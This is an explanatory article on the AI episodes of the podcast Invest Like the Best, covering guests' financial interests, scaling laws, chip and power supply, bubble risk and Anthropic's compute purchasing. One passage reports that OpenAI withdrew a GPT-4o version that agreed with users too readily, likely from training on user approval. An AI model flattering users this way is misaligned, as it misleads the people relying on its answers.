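# Invest Like the Best on AI: scaling, compute and the economics of AGI

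## The podcast, its guests and the terms they use

*Invest Like the Best* is a weekly interview podcast about investing and business. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, an American investor and author, has hosted it since 2016, and his media company, Colossus, publishes it. Most episodes are one long conversation with one guest. By mid-May 2026 the podcast had 578 episodes, with a median length of 70 minutes. Episode 502 came out on 24 November 2026, when the feed had 608 items, so about a hundred releases are unnumbered. The numbering also has occasional errors (two episodes from April 2026 are both numbered 467), so guest and date identify an episode more reliably.

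Colossus says the show is for professional investors, chief executives, entrepreneurs and business strategists. Audience figures are incomplete, but on Castbox, one of many podcast apps, the show had about 30,000 subscribers and 977,000 plays in March 2026.

O'Shaughnessy himself invests in the kind of company he interviews. He started as an intern at his father's quantitative fund manager in 2008 and became its chief executive in 2018, and Franklin Templeton bought the firm in 2021, according to the biography in David Senra's *Patrick O'Shaughnessy, Colossus & Positive Sum* (2025). He founded Colossus in 2020 and also runs Positive Sum, a venture capital firm that backs young technology companies. One chapter of the Senra conversation is titled "Why Media and Investing Are the Same Thing".

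### How AI came to fill the schedule

The AI episodes began two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. O'Shaughnessy phoned an old friend, Jeremiah Lowin, the founder of the data-software company Prefect, for a primer on how the chatbot worked, and decided to record the call. Invest Like the Best released the recording on 13 December 2022 as *Explaining the New AI Paradigm*. The episode explains what a pre-trained transformer is (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT), then discusses how an AI company could defend its position and whether such models would learn to operate other software for their users. On 3 January 2023, the podcast released *The Future of Software Creation*, with Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit.

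By the end of 2023 the subject had moved from software to hardware. In *Real-Time AI & The Future of AI Hardware*, the Invest Like the Best episode right after the one of 5 December 2023, Gavin Uberti of the chip startup Etched explained how a chip built for one type of model differs from a general-purpose one. In December 2024, episode 400 covered labs' difficulties in scaling their models and what those meant for investors. In September 2025 the subject was construction: data centers, electricians' wages and power supply.

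AI became the most common theme of Invest Like the Best in 2026. Four of the 20 episodes released between January and mid-May had titles that referred to AI, compared with six of the 13 released between 8 September and 24 November. According to the show notes, AI came up in all of those 13 except Michael Moritz's episode about his memoir. Even *Building Ro and Why Healthcare Should Be 50% of GDP* (November 2026), an interview with the head of a company that sells weight-loss drugs, included the idea that AI could reduce the price of healthcare to that of a Netflix subscription.

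An episode may come out months after it was recorded. O'Shaughnessy recorded Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital is a large investor in OpenAI, in October 2025, but Colossus held the episode back until 18 February 2026. Anyone grading a forecast should allow for this gap, because four months is a long time in AI.

### The guests

The guests who matter most for AI are public-market investors, venture investors, analysts and company executives. The analysts include Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain and tracks data center construction by satellite. His long episode, *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (Invest Like the Best, 2025), came out on 30 September 2025, and he returned on 23 April 2026. Another analyst, Ben Thompson, who writes the business-strategy newsletter Stratechery, is often mentioned alongside the AI guests. His episode,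 *Platforms, Ecosystems, and Aggregators* (O'Shaughnessy, 2020), is only background here because it is about internet platforms and came out on 2 June 2020, well before ChatGPT. Thompson's theory is that the internet company that owns the relationship with users gains power over its suppliers, and investors have since asked whether an AI lab could become such a company.

Colossus asks readers to sign in for its transcripts. Unofficial transcripts, such as The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, are freely available, but they sometimes attribute lines to the wrong speaker. The last column of the table below therefore follows the notes and chapter lists, and it gives only topics where those sources do.

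| Guest | Role | Episode | Main claim or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public markets** | | | |
| Gavin Baker | Atreides Management | *Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, mid-2026 | Power and chip supply, data centers in space, how to avoid a bubble |
| Modest Proposal | Money manager, under a pseudonym | *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling*, no. 400, 6 Dec 2024 | Limits to scaling, the spread of open models and what both mean for investors |
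| Dan Sundheim | D1 Capital Partners | *The Art of Public and Private Market Investing*, no. 460, 24 Feb 2026 | Netflix and Spotify are useful models for the business of an AI lab |
| Cliff Sosin | CAS Investment Partners | *Owning the Complements to Intelligence*, no. 497, 27 Oct 2026 | Even the smartest AI faces hard limits to prediction; own what gains as intelligence gets cheap |
| **Venture** | | | |
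| Chetan Puttagunta | Benchmark | *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling*, with Modest Proposal | As above, from the private-market side |
| Martin Casado | Andreessen Horowitz | *Frontier Model Economics, AI's Slowdown, and the Cursor Deal*, no. 498, 4 Nov 2026 | Money now turns directly into technical progress |
| Ramtin Naimi | Abstract Ventures | *The State of Venture*, no. 499, 6 Nov 2026 | The market resembles either 2019 or 2021, early in a run or at its top |
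| **Analysts** | | | |
| Dylan Patel | SemiAnalysis | *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout*, no. 442, 30 Sep 2025; *The Infinite Demand for Tokens*, no. 468, 23 Apr 2026 | Reinforcement learning is at an early stage; supply is the constraint |
| Ben Thompson | Stratechery | *Platforms, Ecosystems, and Aggregators*, no. 176, 2 Jun 2020 | Aggregation theory; not about AI |
| **Executives** | | | |
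| Krishna Rao | Finance chief, Anthropic | *Anthropic's CFO on Compute*, no. 471, 13 May 2026 | Everything else at the company rests on buying and allocating compute |
| Gabe Stengel | Chief executive, Rogo (AI for finance) | *Building Investing Superintelligence*, no. 492, 22 Sep 2026 | The best investors will rebuild their firms around AI |
| Noah Shinn | Founder, Instinct (a personal AI agent) | *Building Instinct*, no. 493, 28 Sep 2026 | All software will eventually collapse into one simple interface |
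| Scott Wu | Chief executive, Cognition (the coding agent Devin) | *Cybersecurity, Compute, and the Future of Engineering*, no. 502, 24 Nov 2026 | Major breaches are almost inevitable within six to 12 months |

### Who has money in what

Nearly everyone in the table has a financial interest in what they discuss. Sundheim's firm manages more than $30 billion and owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Since it holds both AI labs, he has little reason to promote one over the other, but he has good reason to want the whole sector to do well. Baker's firm has backed Cerebras, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, so his views on new chip companies bear on his own investments. Rao, Wu, Stengel and Shinn speak for the companies that employ them. Modest Proposal uses a pseudonym, so listeners can't check his holdings.

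Unlike the others, Sosin stays away from the AI build-out altogether, but he does have a financial interest in retail. Roughly 80% of his portfolio is in Carvana, an online seller of used cars, and he claims that AI agents will push customers towards the lowest-cost provider. Whether that helps Carvana depends on its costs.

The host's interests are harder to follow because his firm, Positive Sum, invests in companies that sponsor the show or supply its guests. Rogo is the clearest case. It advertises on the show, and its chief executive was the guest in September 2026. Positive Sum had joined its $160 million funding round that April, according to Financial IT's *Rogo Raises $160M Series D to Scale the Agentic Platform for Finance* (2026). Vanta, which sells security and compliance software, also sponsors the show, and the biography in *Patrick O'Shaughnessy, Colossus & Positive Sum* lists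 it as a Positive Sum holding. Christina Cacioppo, who works at Vanta, was the guest on 20 October 2026. The episode notes include a Vanta advertisement a few lines below her introduction, offering listeners $1,000 off. Positive Sum also holds a stake in Etched, Uberti's chip company.

The list may well be longer. *Positive Sum*, from the investor database SuperScout, adds Cognition, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (whose co-founder Sergey Levine appeared on the podcast in March 2026) and the sponsor Ridgeline. These entries could be out of date, and a third-party database is weaker evidence than a funding announcement. *Positive Sum VC*, from the NFX database, lists Baker's Atreides and Kushner's Thrive among the firms that invest alongside Positive Sum.

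In the Lowin episode, O'Shaughnessy told listeners that Positive Sum had invested in Prefect, and he disclosed a stake in the research platform Tegus during its advertisement. The written notes for the Stengel, Cacioppo and Wu episodes include no such disclosure, though he may well have made one aloud, as he did with Prefect.

The guests can still be right. Rao knows things about Anthropic's spending that no outsider could, and Patel counts chips and data centers for a living. The bigger problem is who gets invited. Investors tend to appear after good years. Invest Like the Best introduced Alex Sacerdote of Whale Rock, another 2026 guest, by saying that his funds had compounded at roughly 44% over three years. An investor who lost clients by sitting out the AI boom is less likely to be invited, and so is a founder whose AI company failed. Listeners will therefore hear a lot about scarce computing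 power, fast-growing revenue and which companies will win. The questions lean that way too, with chapters such as "Is Late Stage the Safe Bet?" and "Where She Would Invest Today".

The table includes no safety researchers, regulators, labor economists or residents near the new data centers, who have either no position to defend or a different kind of stake. Some of their concerns still reach the show. Naimi reported that more term sheets (preliminary investment offers) had been pulled or renegotiated in recent weeks than at any time since 2021. Geoffrey Canada, who founded the charity Harlem Children's Zone, talked in November 2026 about what young people fear from AI. But nobody in the table is there mainly to argue that the technology is dangerous or the spending a mistake, and the guests' silence on those points is weak evidence that they have considered and dismissed those arguments.

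### The terms

Most of the AI conversations assume the listener knows a few terms. A model reads and writes text in tokens of a few characters each, and AI companies price their services by the token. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a model, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text and other data. Later training includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Inference is running the finished model for users. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses during inference to reason before it answers, so a lab can get a better answer to a hard question by letting the model reason for longer. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time.

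A scaling law is the measured regularity that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In its simplest form,

L = a·C^(-b)

where L is the loss (the average error in predicting the next token), C is the compute used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of roughly 11%. A loss of 2.00 becomes 1.78. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The improvement is dependable and very expensive, which is why the price of chips comes up in almost every one of these conversations.

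Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), with an exponent for compute close to the 0.05 used above. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. (Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic, Rao's employer.) They advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher using the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. They also added a constant to the formula for the part of text that no model can predict, so the loss approaches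 a floor above zero.

Both papers measure error at predicting text, not usefulness. A lower error, or loss, does not translate at any fixed rate into better legal advice or more revenue. Guests who argue from the curve to a company's value add steps of their own, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

GPUs are the AI chips of Nvidia and AMD, TPUs are Google's and Trainium is Amazon's. Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia's chips. A neocloud is a newer company that rents out AI chips, and a neolab is a young AI lab trying to catch up with the established ones. Naimi knew of one neolab that planned to spend $1 billion on a single training run.

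Much of the argument about whether AI investment is profitable uses three financial terms. Capex, or capital expenditure, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centers. The company pays at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the asset's expected life, which is called depreciation. For example, $10 billion of chips expected to last five years reduces profit by $2 billion a year. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the earlier profits were overstated. ROIC, or return on invested capital, is a company's after-tax operating profit divided by the capital put into the business. A company that has invested $50 billion and earns $5 billion a year has an ROIC of 10%, which investors compare with the cost of the capital.

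Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription or usage revenue scaled up to a year. The $30 billion in the title of Rao's episode therefore means revenue of about $2.5 billion a month at the time, not $30 billion already earned. A fast-growing company will have earned much less than its ARR over the past year. "Run rate" usually means the same thing as ARR, as when O'Shaughnessy writes that Cognition passed a $1 billion run rate less than two years after its first dollar of revenue. Founders' figures generally need close reading. The $1 billion a year that flows through Instinct is what its users spend on flights, meals and so on, and the company keeps only a share of it. At its reported growth of roughly 10% a day, Instinct would grow 17-fold in a month, so that rate can hold only for a short time.

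AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at roughly human level across most tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI beyond the best humans. Guests use both terms loosely, so two people who agree on a date for AGI may have quite different systems in mind.

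## Scaling laws, chips and competition between the labs

By late 2024, frontier models were improving less than their makers had expected from the extra compute. Guests on *Invest Like the Best* have argued about the cause ever since. Some blamed a shortage of training text, and others blamed a shortage of suitable chips. The cause matters to investors because it affects who can compete. A small team may find a way around a lack of text, but only a very rich company can buy hundreds of thousands of next-generation chips.

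In 2024, Gavin Baker discussed scaling laws, synthetic data and the rivalry between the largest technology firms on the Invest Like the Best episode *AI, Semiconductors, and the Robotic Frontier*. According to twobytwo's notes of the same title, he initially thought that incumbents with data, compute and capital had the advantage. Later that year, two other investors gave a reason to doubt this view.

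### The case that text was running out

Chetan Puttagunta of Benchmark and the pseudonymous Modest Proposal were guests on Invest Like the Best's *Capital, Compute & AI Scaling*, released on 6 December 2024. Longport's *In the past six to eight weeks, the investment logic of AI* contains a rough translation of the whole conversation. It doesn't label the speakers, so some attributions are based on its summary and the host's questions.

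Puttagunta said every lab had seen the gains from pre-training level off. The models had already been trained on nearly all the text people have written. Labs had hoped to make up the difference with synthetic (model-written) data, but this had not kept pre-training improving at its earlier rate.

DeepMind's Chinchilla work found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the text, and a hundred times the compute for ten times the text. A lab that has already used most of the public internet can't find ten times as much public text.

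The labs were therefore turning to test-time compute. As Puttagunta described it, the model proposes a range of solutions and pursues several in parallel, while a verifier judges which are worth developing. He was unsure how far this would go, because the model might soon run out of useful solutions to try and nobody knew whether verifiers would keep improving with more compute. He also expected only a minority of queries to use long reasoning, because people hate waiting. That last guess looks too cautious, since by September 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was keeping several ChatGPT accounts so that he could run more Deep Research jobs, which take up to 45 minutes each.

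Modest Proposal liked the shift toward test-time compute for financial reasons. With pre-training, a company might spend $20 billion to $40 billion on equipment, train a model for nine to 12 months and then hope for customers. With test-time compute, the company incurs much of the cost only when somebody uses the model, so spending follows revenue more closely.

Both guests thought a pause in pre-training would help small teams. Puttagunta had recently seen groups of two to five people match frontier models in particular uses for less than $1 million. They started from open models, chiefly Meta's Llama, which anyone could download and adapt. Benchmark had avoided model companies because a first training run could cost $1 billion, twice the size of its fund, but it had just invested in one.

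This part of the argument has held up poorly. Puttagunta thought small teams were no longer very short of GPUs. But reasoning models use far more compute per answer, and Baker later recalled that GPU rental prices rose after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released one in January 2025. Llama also fell behind, and Chinese labs became the main source of strong open models. In the May 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Baker said frontier models were earning the overwhelming majority of the money at the model layer, which he had not expected. He added that some companies build a prototype on a frontier model and then switch to something cheaper, so the pattern may not last.

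Modest Proposal's worst call was on Anthropic. He admired its researchers and its Sonnet model but thought the company had no viable strategy, because few consumers knew of it and free Llama models were competing for business customers. He took its $4 billion funding round as evidence against pre-training, reasoning that a lab that believed in scaling would need far more. Less than a year later, Patel put Anthropic's revenue at $7 billion to $8 billion, nearly all of it from writing code. To be fair, both guests had warned at the time that everything they were saying might be wrong within three months.

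### Baker's answer: the chips were late

Baker gave a different explanation in Invest Like the Best's *Nvidia v. Google, Scaling Laws, and the Economics of AI* (2025), released on 9 December 2025. He thought that pre-training had paused because the labs lacked the hardware for a bigger run. In the unofficial transcript from Versolexis, his reasoning goes as follows:

1. During pre-training, all the chips have to work as one machine and constantly share results. Baker calls such a cluster "coherent". xAI, Elon Musk's lab, managed this with about 200,000 Hoppers, and he believes that was the practical limit.
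2. A larger run had to wait for Blackwell, which arrived late because it was so hard to install. A Hopper rack weighs roughly 1,000 pounds, draws 30 kilowatts and uses air cooling. A Blackwell rack weighs 3,000 pounds, draws 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Large deployments began only three or four months before the episode.
3. This left a gap of about 18 months, from mid-2024, in which pre-training could not have advanced. Models got better anyway because labs had found two other uses for compute: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and test-time compute. "Reasoning kind of saved AI," he said.
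4. Google didn't need Blackwell, because it had newer TPUs of its own. It trained Gemini 3 on them and stated that pre-training still scaled.

Baker expected the gains to multiply as labs applied their reasoning methods to much better base models, so he thought the first models trained on Blackwell should be very good.

To show how much reasoning had mattered, Baker cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. He said that scores took four years to rise from 0 to 8%, then jumped to 95% in three months when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. The ARC Prize, which runs the test, has lower figures. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 18% in September 2024. The big jump came that December with a preview of o3, which scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The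 public version of o3, released in April 2025, scored 53% at its medium setting.

Baker was right that there was a huge jump within about three months, but he exaggerated its size and credited the wrong model. The o3 result also shows how much test-time compute further gains can require, since the last 12 points took 172 times the computation.

His evidence on pre-training is weaker. Gemini 3 was one model, and the claim that it confirmed the scaling law came from the company selling it. An outsider would need the error measurements from several training runs to check that claim. Better data or a better design could also have produced a stronger model. Still, Gemini 3 is evidence against the idea that pre-training could no longer improve models.

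### Patel on data, size and the cost of serving

Patel's September 2025 episode complicates Baker's account because it describes a bigger pre-training run during the supposed gap. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 much larger than its predecessors. According to Patel, the model was "quite a bit smarter", but OpenAI couldn't serve it at a reasonable cost and speed. OpenAI had also struggled to get 100,000 GPUs to work together and had too little data for a model of that size.

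Patel explained that a model given new material tends to memorize it before it learns the general rule, much as a student might before a vocabulary test. If a lab keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the model has room to memorize everything and may never need to generalize, which can make it worse than a smaller one.

Patel's account is therefore consistent with both Puttagunta's text shortage and Baker's hardware problems, and it adds the cost of running the finished model. A lab with a fixed number of chips can serve a good model to many people or an excellent one to a few. Patel said OpenAI chose to keep GPT-5 about the same size as GPT-4o, reach more users and offer extra thinking time to those who wanted it. He himself used Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet far more than the larger Opus because Opus was slow, though he knew it was smarter.

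None of this made him doubt the scaling law, which he believes has held over more than ten orders of magnitude of compute. Each step up in ability takes about ten times the compute, but he doesn't consider that a diminishing return, because the steps grow in value. He compares them to differences in work experience. A company of experienced engineers can do things that a company of high-school students never could, even though only about ten years separate them. The comparison works only if the next tenfold increase in compute adds the equivalent of another ten years of experience, which is still in dispute.

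Patel thought that labs had nearly used up text but had barely started on video, images and audio. Reinforcement learning was at an even earlier stage: "I think we've thrown the first ball." It depends on practice environments. One is a fake Amazon store in which the model must find and buy the right deodorant. Others involve cleaning up a messy table of addresses or solving math puzzles that get gradually harder. Tasks without a clear-cut answer, such as a medical case, can also work if a second model grades the attempt against written instructions. Patel counted about 40 startups building these environments and wasn't sure that any would survive, because the labs also build their own.

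### Why the cheapest tokens might win

Baker said AI was the first technology in his career in which being the low-cost producer mattered. Apple did not become valuable by making the cheapest phones, nor Microsoft by making the cheapest software. A copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing to run, but an AI model uses compute every time it answers. A company with cheaper compute can charge less, or use more compute for each answer at the same price.

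In late 2025 Google had that advantage. Patel also thought so, because Google designs its own TPUs and runs its own models on them. Baker argued that it would be rational for Google to run AI at a margin of minus 30%, since its search business could pay for the losses. Suppose a batch of tokens costs Google $1.30 to produce and it charges $1.00. A rival with costs of $2.00 that matches the price loses a full dollar on every dollar of sales, and has to keep asking investors for the money. If the investors give up first, Google may end up with most of the market. (The minus 30% is Baker's figure, but the prices are only an illustration.)

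He expected newer Nvidia chips to undermine this plan. The first Blackwell systems, GB200, were hard to get running. Their successor, GB300, fits into the same racks, so data centers could adopt it quickly. Baker predicted that companies running their own GB300s would become the cheapest producers, especially if they didn't have to pay a cloud provider's margin. If a rival's cost in the example fell to $0.90, the rival would make money at the price where Google loses 30 cents, and Google's shareholders might lose patience. Baker thought the next generation, Rubin, would widen the gap.

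Part of the problem, in his view, was how Google makes TPUs. Google does most of the high-level design, and Broadcom turns it into a physical chip and manages the manufacturer, at a gross margin of 50 to 55%. On perhaps $30 billion of TPUs in 2027, Broadcom's gross profit would be about $15 billion. Its entire semiconductor division costs about $5 billion a year to operate, so Google could in theory hire everyone there at double pay and still save $5 billion. Google had instead brought in a cheaper partner, MediaTek. Baker suspected that dividing the work between suppliers had led Google to choose more conservative designs, just as Nvidia and AMD were moving to a new GPU every year.

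In May 2026 he said that his prediction had come true. He compared labs by the Pareto frontier, the models that no rival beats on both intelligence and cost. He said Google had dominated it nine months earlier, but Anthropic and OpenAI now did. xAI's Grok 4.3 was also on the frontier, and Gemini 3.1 barely was. He blamed Google's decline on conservative choices in its eighth-generation TPU.

There are two difficulties with this. First, outsiders mostly see prices, and they can't infer much about costs from those if the seller is willing to lose money. Baker himself suspected that Google was subsidizing Gemini 3.1 out of pride. Second, in December he had credited the low costs of Anthropic, one of his new leaders, to its use of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so its rise is not clean evidence that Nvidia's chips beat Google's.

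It isn't clear that any one company can be the cheapest in general. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, a 2026 interview, Patel explained that the cost of a token depends on how quickly the user wants it. A chip might serve 100 users at 10 tokens per second each, for a total of 1,000 tokens per second. The same chip serving one user at 250 tokens per second produces a quarter as many, so each token costs four times as much. Cost also depends on how well the model fits the chip. DeepSeek designed its model around Nvidia's Hopper, and it runs poorly on TPUs. Patel's firm tests about 15 types of chip every day and publishes the results, but at the time of the interview it was still adding TPUs and Trainium.

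Patel also estimated that the cost of a given quality of answer falls about 60-fold a year, largely through better software. At that rate, a chip that halves the cost is worth about two months of software progress. Better chips still give a lab an advantage if every lab improves its software equally fast, but the lab could lose that whole advantage by falling a few months behind in software.

### Learning from users

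Baker used to say that most foundation models were the fastest-depreciating assets in history. A lab spent heavily on one, and within months a rival had something better. Google, Netflix and Amazon were better protected because their users' behavior produced data that improved their products. A pre-trained model didn't learn much from its users after release. Labs could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they had trouble using them to improve the model.

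Baker believes reasoning has started to change this. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and users can supply one. If many people ask similar questions and consistently like certain answers, the lab can reward the model for whatever reasoning led to them. Sales and customer support offer firmer signals, such as whether the customer bought something or asked for a human. More users would then mean a better model, which would attract more users. He stressed that this feedback loop was only beginning.

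Another advantage of the leading labs, in his account, is that each has an unreleased model better than the one it sells and uses it to help train the next. He took the failure of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to catch up, despite all their money, as a sign of how hard the work had become.

But a user's approval is a much weaker signal than a correct answer in mathematics, because people like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily, and it later said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed. The labs also may not get all the useful data. Patel pointed out that when programmers use Anthropic's models through the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic sees only the prompts and responses, while Cursor sees how people work with the code. Cursor could use that data to train its own model for part of the job. The feedback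 loop may therefore strengthen some application companies against the labs that supply them.

### How the forecasts turned out

Baker made two other testable predictions in his December 2025 episode. He expected xAI to release the first Blackwell-trained model, in early 2026, because it built data centers faster than anyone else and would help Nvidia work out the bugs. He also expected the American lead over Chinese open models to "blow out", because China was pushing its labs towards domestic chips, which looked acceptable next to Hopper but not next to Blackwell. DeepSeek had admitted in a technical paper that it was short of compute. Baker thought China would recognize in late 2026 that the push towards domestic chips was a mistake.

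| Claim | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modest Proposal: Anthropic has no viable strategy | Dec 2024 | Wrong. Its ARR had reached about $50 billion by the time of Baker's May 2026 episode |
| Baker: xAI will have the first Blackwell-trained model | Dec 2025 | Probably wrong. OpenAI appears to have been first |
| Baker: Google will lose its cost lead | Dec 2025 | Right by Baker's own account in May 2026, without independent cost figures |
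| Baker: the US lead over Chinese open models will grow sharply | Dec 2025 | Unclear. The best of them were still some months behind in late 2026 |

The xAI verdict is based on OpenAI's February 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI said the model was trained on GB200 systems. OpenAI did not say whether that included pre-training, so Baker could still be right if his claim is read as covering only pre-training.

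The China forecast is harder to judge because Baker gave no number for the gap, and a lag of some months could be longer or shorter than before. He also thought Nvidia would probably be able to sell Blackwell in China again, which would make Chinese open models competitive again. Patel was more impressed by China's position. He ranked ByteDance among the world's three largest GPU users and thought China could build a 10-gigawatt data center within a few years if it chose to.

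In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. This doesn't refute Baker's forecast, which was about the cost of producing tokens. But even if Google has lost its cost lead, it may be able to stay at the frontier without the cheapest chips because it can pay for its AI from search revenue.

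## Power, chip supply and the returns on AI spending

Google can cover its AI costs with search revenue, but a data center also needs what Gavin Baker calls "watts and wafers", meaning electricity and the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. In the May 2026 conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he expected the electricity shortage to start easing in 2027 or 2028. He was less eager for the wafer shortage to end, because he thought it might be preventing a bubble.

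### Power

Baker explained in December 2025 why scarce power helps the makers of the best chips. In his example, from Versolexis, a company has enough power for one data center. With the most advanced chips, the data center costs $50 billion and brings in $25 billion a year. With the company's own cheaper chips, it costs $35 billion but brings in only $8 billion a year, because those chips produce fewer tokens per watt. Spending the extra $15 billion brings in $17 billion more revenue every year. Baker concluded that when power is the limit, the price of compute is irrelevant.

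The example doesn't quite show that. The expensive data center earns 50 cents a year per dollar invested and the cheap one 23 cents, so the expensive one would be the better investment even with unlimited power. If the cheap one earned $20 billion a year instead, it would return 57 cents per dollar, and a company with plenty of power would build more of those. A company with only one site would still earn $5 billion a year more from the expensive chips, so scarce power does favor the best chips, but their price still matters because the company would need three years of that extra revenue to recover the extra $15 billion.

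Baker expected natural gas and solar to end the power shortage, since the US builds nuclear plants too slowly. Turbine makers had been reluctant to expand, but Caterpillar had announced a 75% increase in capacity over the next few years, and other companies were converting jet engines into generators. Baker expected there to be enough generators in 2027 or 2028, assuming no big political backlash, which he considered a real possibility. He said the head of data center investing at a large private equity firm now worried much more about zoning and approvals than about energy or chips.

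Baker's long-term answer to both problems is to put data centers in orbit. Each satellite would be about the size of a Blackwell rack, with solar wings perhaps 500 feet long on each side, and lasers would link the satellites. The panels would always be in sunlight, so they would need no batteries. Critics usually object that the satellites would be hard to cool and could not be repaired. Baker said in December that cooling in space was free, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. By the standard formula, a two-sided panel at 60°C radiates roughly 1.2 kilowatts per square meter. A 120-kilowatt rack would therefore need about 100 square meters of panel, plus more to offset the heat it absorbs from the sun and the Earth. That size is large but plausible, and in May Baker described a radiator hundreds of feet long. He also pointed out that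 SpaceX already cools thousands of Starlink satellites, though the newest run at only about 20 kilowatts. He conceded that nobody will fix a broken rack until robots can work in orbit. The plan also needs many flights by Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, and Baker thought it would take five or six years to relieve the power shortage this way.

### Wafers and the risk of a bubble

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has expanded more slowly than its customers want because its managers fear building too much capacity. Baker guessed that Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, perhaps $3 trillion, if TSMC expanded as fast as Nvidia would like.

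He thinks the slow pace may be a good thing. Canals, railroads and the internet all produced bubbles, which he says followed much the same pattern. Investors correctly saw that the technology was important, the doubters gave up, and the money paid for more capacity than customers could use. A crash followed, and it was worse if the builders had borrowed. TSMC's caution could prevent overbuilding by limiting the supply of chips for data centers.

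This works only while TSMC stays ahead. Baker put Intel and Samsung nine to 15 months behind it and expected one of them to expand aggressively, which would force the others to follow. In December he had called TSMC's caution a mistake for this reason. The two views are compatible, because a policy that loses TSMC customers could still protect AI investors. TSMC's capacity decisions are the one thing he would watch for signs of a bubble.

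Baker also saw two differences from the internet bubble of 2000. Companies were paying for the build-out mostly from their operating cash flow, and every GPU was in use, whereas 99% of the fiber-optic cable laid in the 1990s had sat idle. The first difference applies more to Google or Microsoft than to the AI labs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, all of which sell it chips or computing capacity. Telecom equipment makers also lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when those customers failed.

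Seeing a bubble coming doesn't necessarily help an investor. Baker described George Vanderheiden, a Fidelity fund manager who avoided internet stocks in 1999 and put about 80% of his fund into tobacco companies and homebuilders. His clients lost patience, and he retired in early 2000, just before his holdings began to far outperform the Nasdaq. By May 2026 Baker was getting a little worried. Every investor he knew who was like him was bullish on memory chips, and the shares of the least reliable suppliers had risen the most.

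### How Anthropic buys compute

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, discussed buying and allocating compute in his episode of 13 May 2026. According to the show notes in Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic holds daily meetings to decide who gets its compute. Rao said he spent 30 to 40% of his time on the subject. In the transcript from Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." A lab that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier.

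A lab has to order compute long before it knows how much it will need. Rao calls the range of possible outcomes over the next one to two years the "cone of uncertainty". A company with revenue of $30 billion a year would reach about $94 billion after a year if it grew 10% a month, and about $161 billion if it grew 15%. Anthropic was earning about $2 for every $1 it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, the company would need $47 billion of compute a year on the slower path and about $80 billion on the faster one. If it orders for the faster path and ends up on the slower one, it pays $80 billion out of $94 billion, which leaves $14 billion for salaries and everything else. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may have to turn away $67 billion of business.

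Rao's main protection is flexibility. Anthropic uses several generations of Trainium, TPUs and GPUs, and has written its own compilers and scheduling software to move work between them. The same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the evening. Building this flexibility takes years of engineering. Rao recalled that people thought Anthropic was crazy to use TPUs when everyone else used GPUs.

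He gave no fixed percentages for how Anthropic divides its compute. Model development comes first, and Anthropic won't cut its share below a minimum even if customers suffer. Employees also get a share, because Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code and speeds up research, though Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling that share instead. Customers use the rest. Teams argue for compute based on the expected return.

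Rao prefers to divide all revenue by the whole compute bill, including research, rather than treat compute as a cost that rises with each sale. Most of the compute Anthropic used in the first quarter had been ordered about a year earlier, and revenue more than tripled without much new capacity.

### Checking Rao's figures

Rao said Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $30 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's own announcements, which Willison (2026) collected, match this and give $47 billion for May. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) repeated that figure from Bloomberg in August, and Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates $80 billion for the end of October. These figures imply growth of about 15% a month since March, the faster path in the example above, but only about 7% a month from July to October.

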